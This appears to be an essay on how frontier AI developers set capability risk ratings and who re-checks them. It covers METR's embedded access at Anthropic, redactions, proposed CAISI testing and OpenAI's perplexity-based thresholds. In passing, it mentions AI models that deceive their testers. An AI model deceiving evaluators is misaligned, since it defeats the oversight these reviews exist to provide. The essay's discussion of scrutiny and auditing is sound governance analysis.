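AI developers have one reason to give high ratings that banks don't, which is that a High rating for cybersecurity helps them show customers that a product is powerful. No bank advertises how many tier 1 models it has. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His post went further than OpenAI's own system card, which described the rating as a precaution taken without definitive evidence.

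Publicity doesn't explain the research threshold nearly as well. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic put it in a prospectus, where US law can make the company liable to investors for leaving out an important fact. The risk of a lawsuit seems the better explanation, though METR's report five days earlier may also have mattered. If liability produces candour, a developer that isn't selling shares has less reason to be candid.

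More ratings would help distinguish these motives. A company that cares mainly about publicity is likely to give generous ratings for skills that customers want, such as finding security flaws, and to be reluctant to admit that a model deceives its testers. A company that fears lawsuits is likely to be frank about both.

### Who re-examines a low rating

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way for outsiders to learn what the company knows without making its secrets public. METR may publish its conclusions without approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.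 Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic compares the six independent evaluators working inside the company to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Mother Jones' *The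 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered a job to one co-author of METR's November report during the project. The researcher declined, and METR's rules would now require someone in that position to step aside.

These are good reasons not to call METR an examiner. However, for the February and August reports, it checked whether a favourable rating was right, which auditors of Fannie Mae's models and New York's hiring tools did not do. Before a pilot review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also gave METR the internal evidence behind its decision that the model was below a threshold for autonomy. METR warned that its methods at the time wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

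Company control over publication has mattered in some cases but not others. Anthropic could have vetoed an October review of its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the November investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development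 Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument has some merit, but the redactions mean that readers now have to trust METR on matters where they previously had to trust Anthropic.

METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. OpenAI published research in November that found only a small increase in its rate of progress, but the figures are self-reported. As long as access is voluntary, the most open company will get the most scrutiny, and a company that wants to hide its rating can refuse access.

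Compulsory tests would remove that choice. In June 2026 Amodei called for technical testing of frontier models, modelled on aviation, where a manufacturer can't exempt an aircraft by declaring it safe. A proposed US framework would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, for evaluation before release. Its main strength is that it would cover low-rated models as well as high-rated ones. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could release its model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. If CAISI could complete ten evaluations a year and developers released 25 frontier models, 15 would reach the public without a finished evaluation.

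Whether statutory audits would catch a wrong rating depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own framework will find that a model rated below High received the safeguards for that rating. To find a wrong rating, the auditor has to repeat some of the tests or examine the raw results. A public register of approved auditors, which California legislators proposed in 2025, could screen out people with a stake in the developer, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to check a low rating.

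OpenAI's proposal for common standards has a similar gap. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limit would rest mainly on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4.

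OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are difficult to compare between developers and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, although a single number sounds harder to dispute than "many well-protected systems". OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The demand for proof would begin only when a developer's own measurement showed a model reaching the limit, so a model measured just short of it would be exempt.

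A frontier developer has far fewer models than a bank with 600 low-tier models, which has to sample them. An evaluator could plausibly re-test every one of the developer's models, provided the list came from training records and not from what the company considers "frontier". The list would have to include models the public never sees. Most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased models, which the evaluators knew only by code names.
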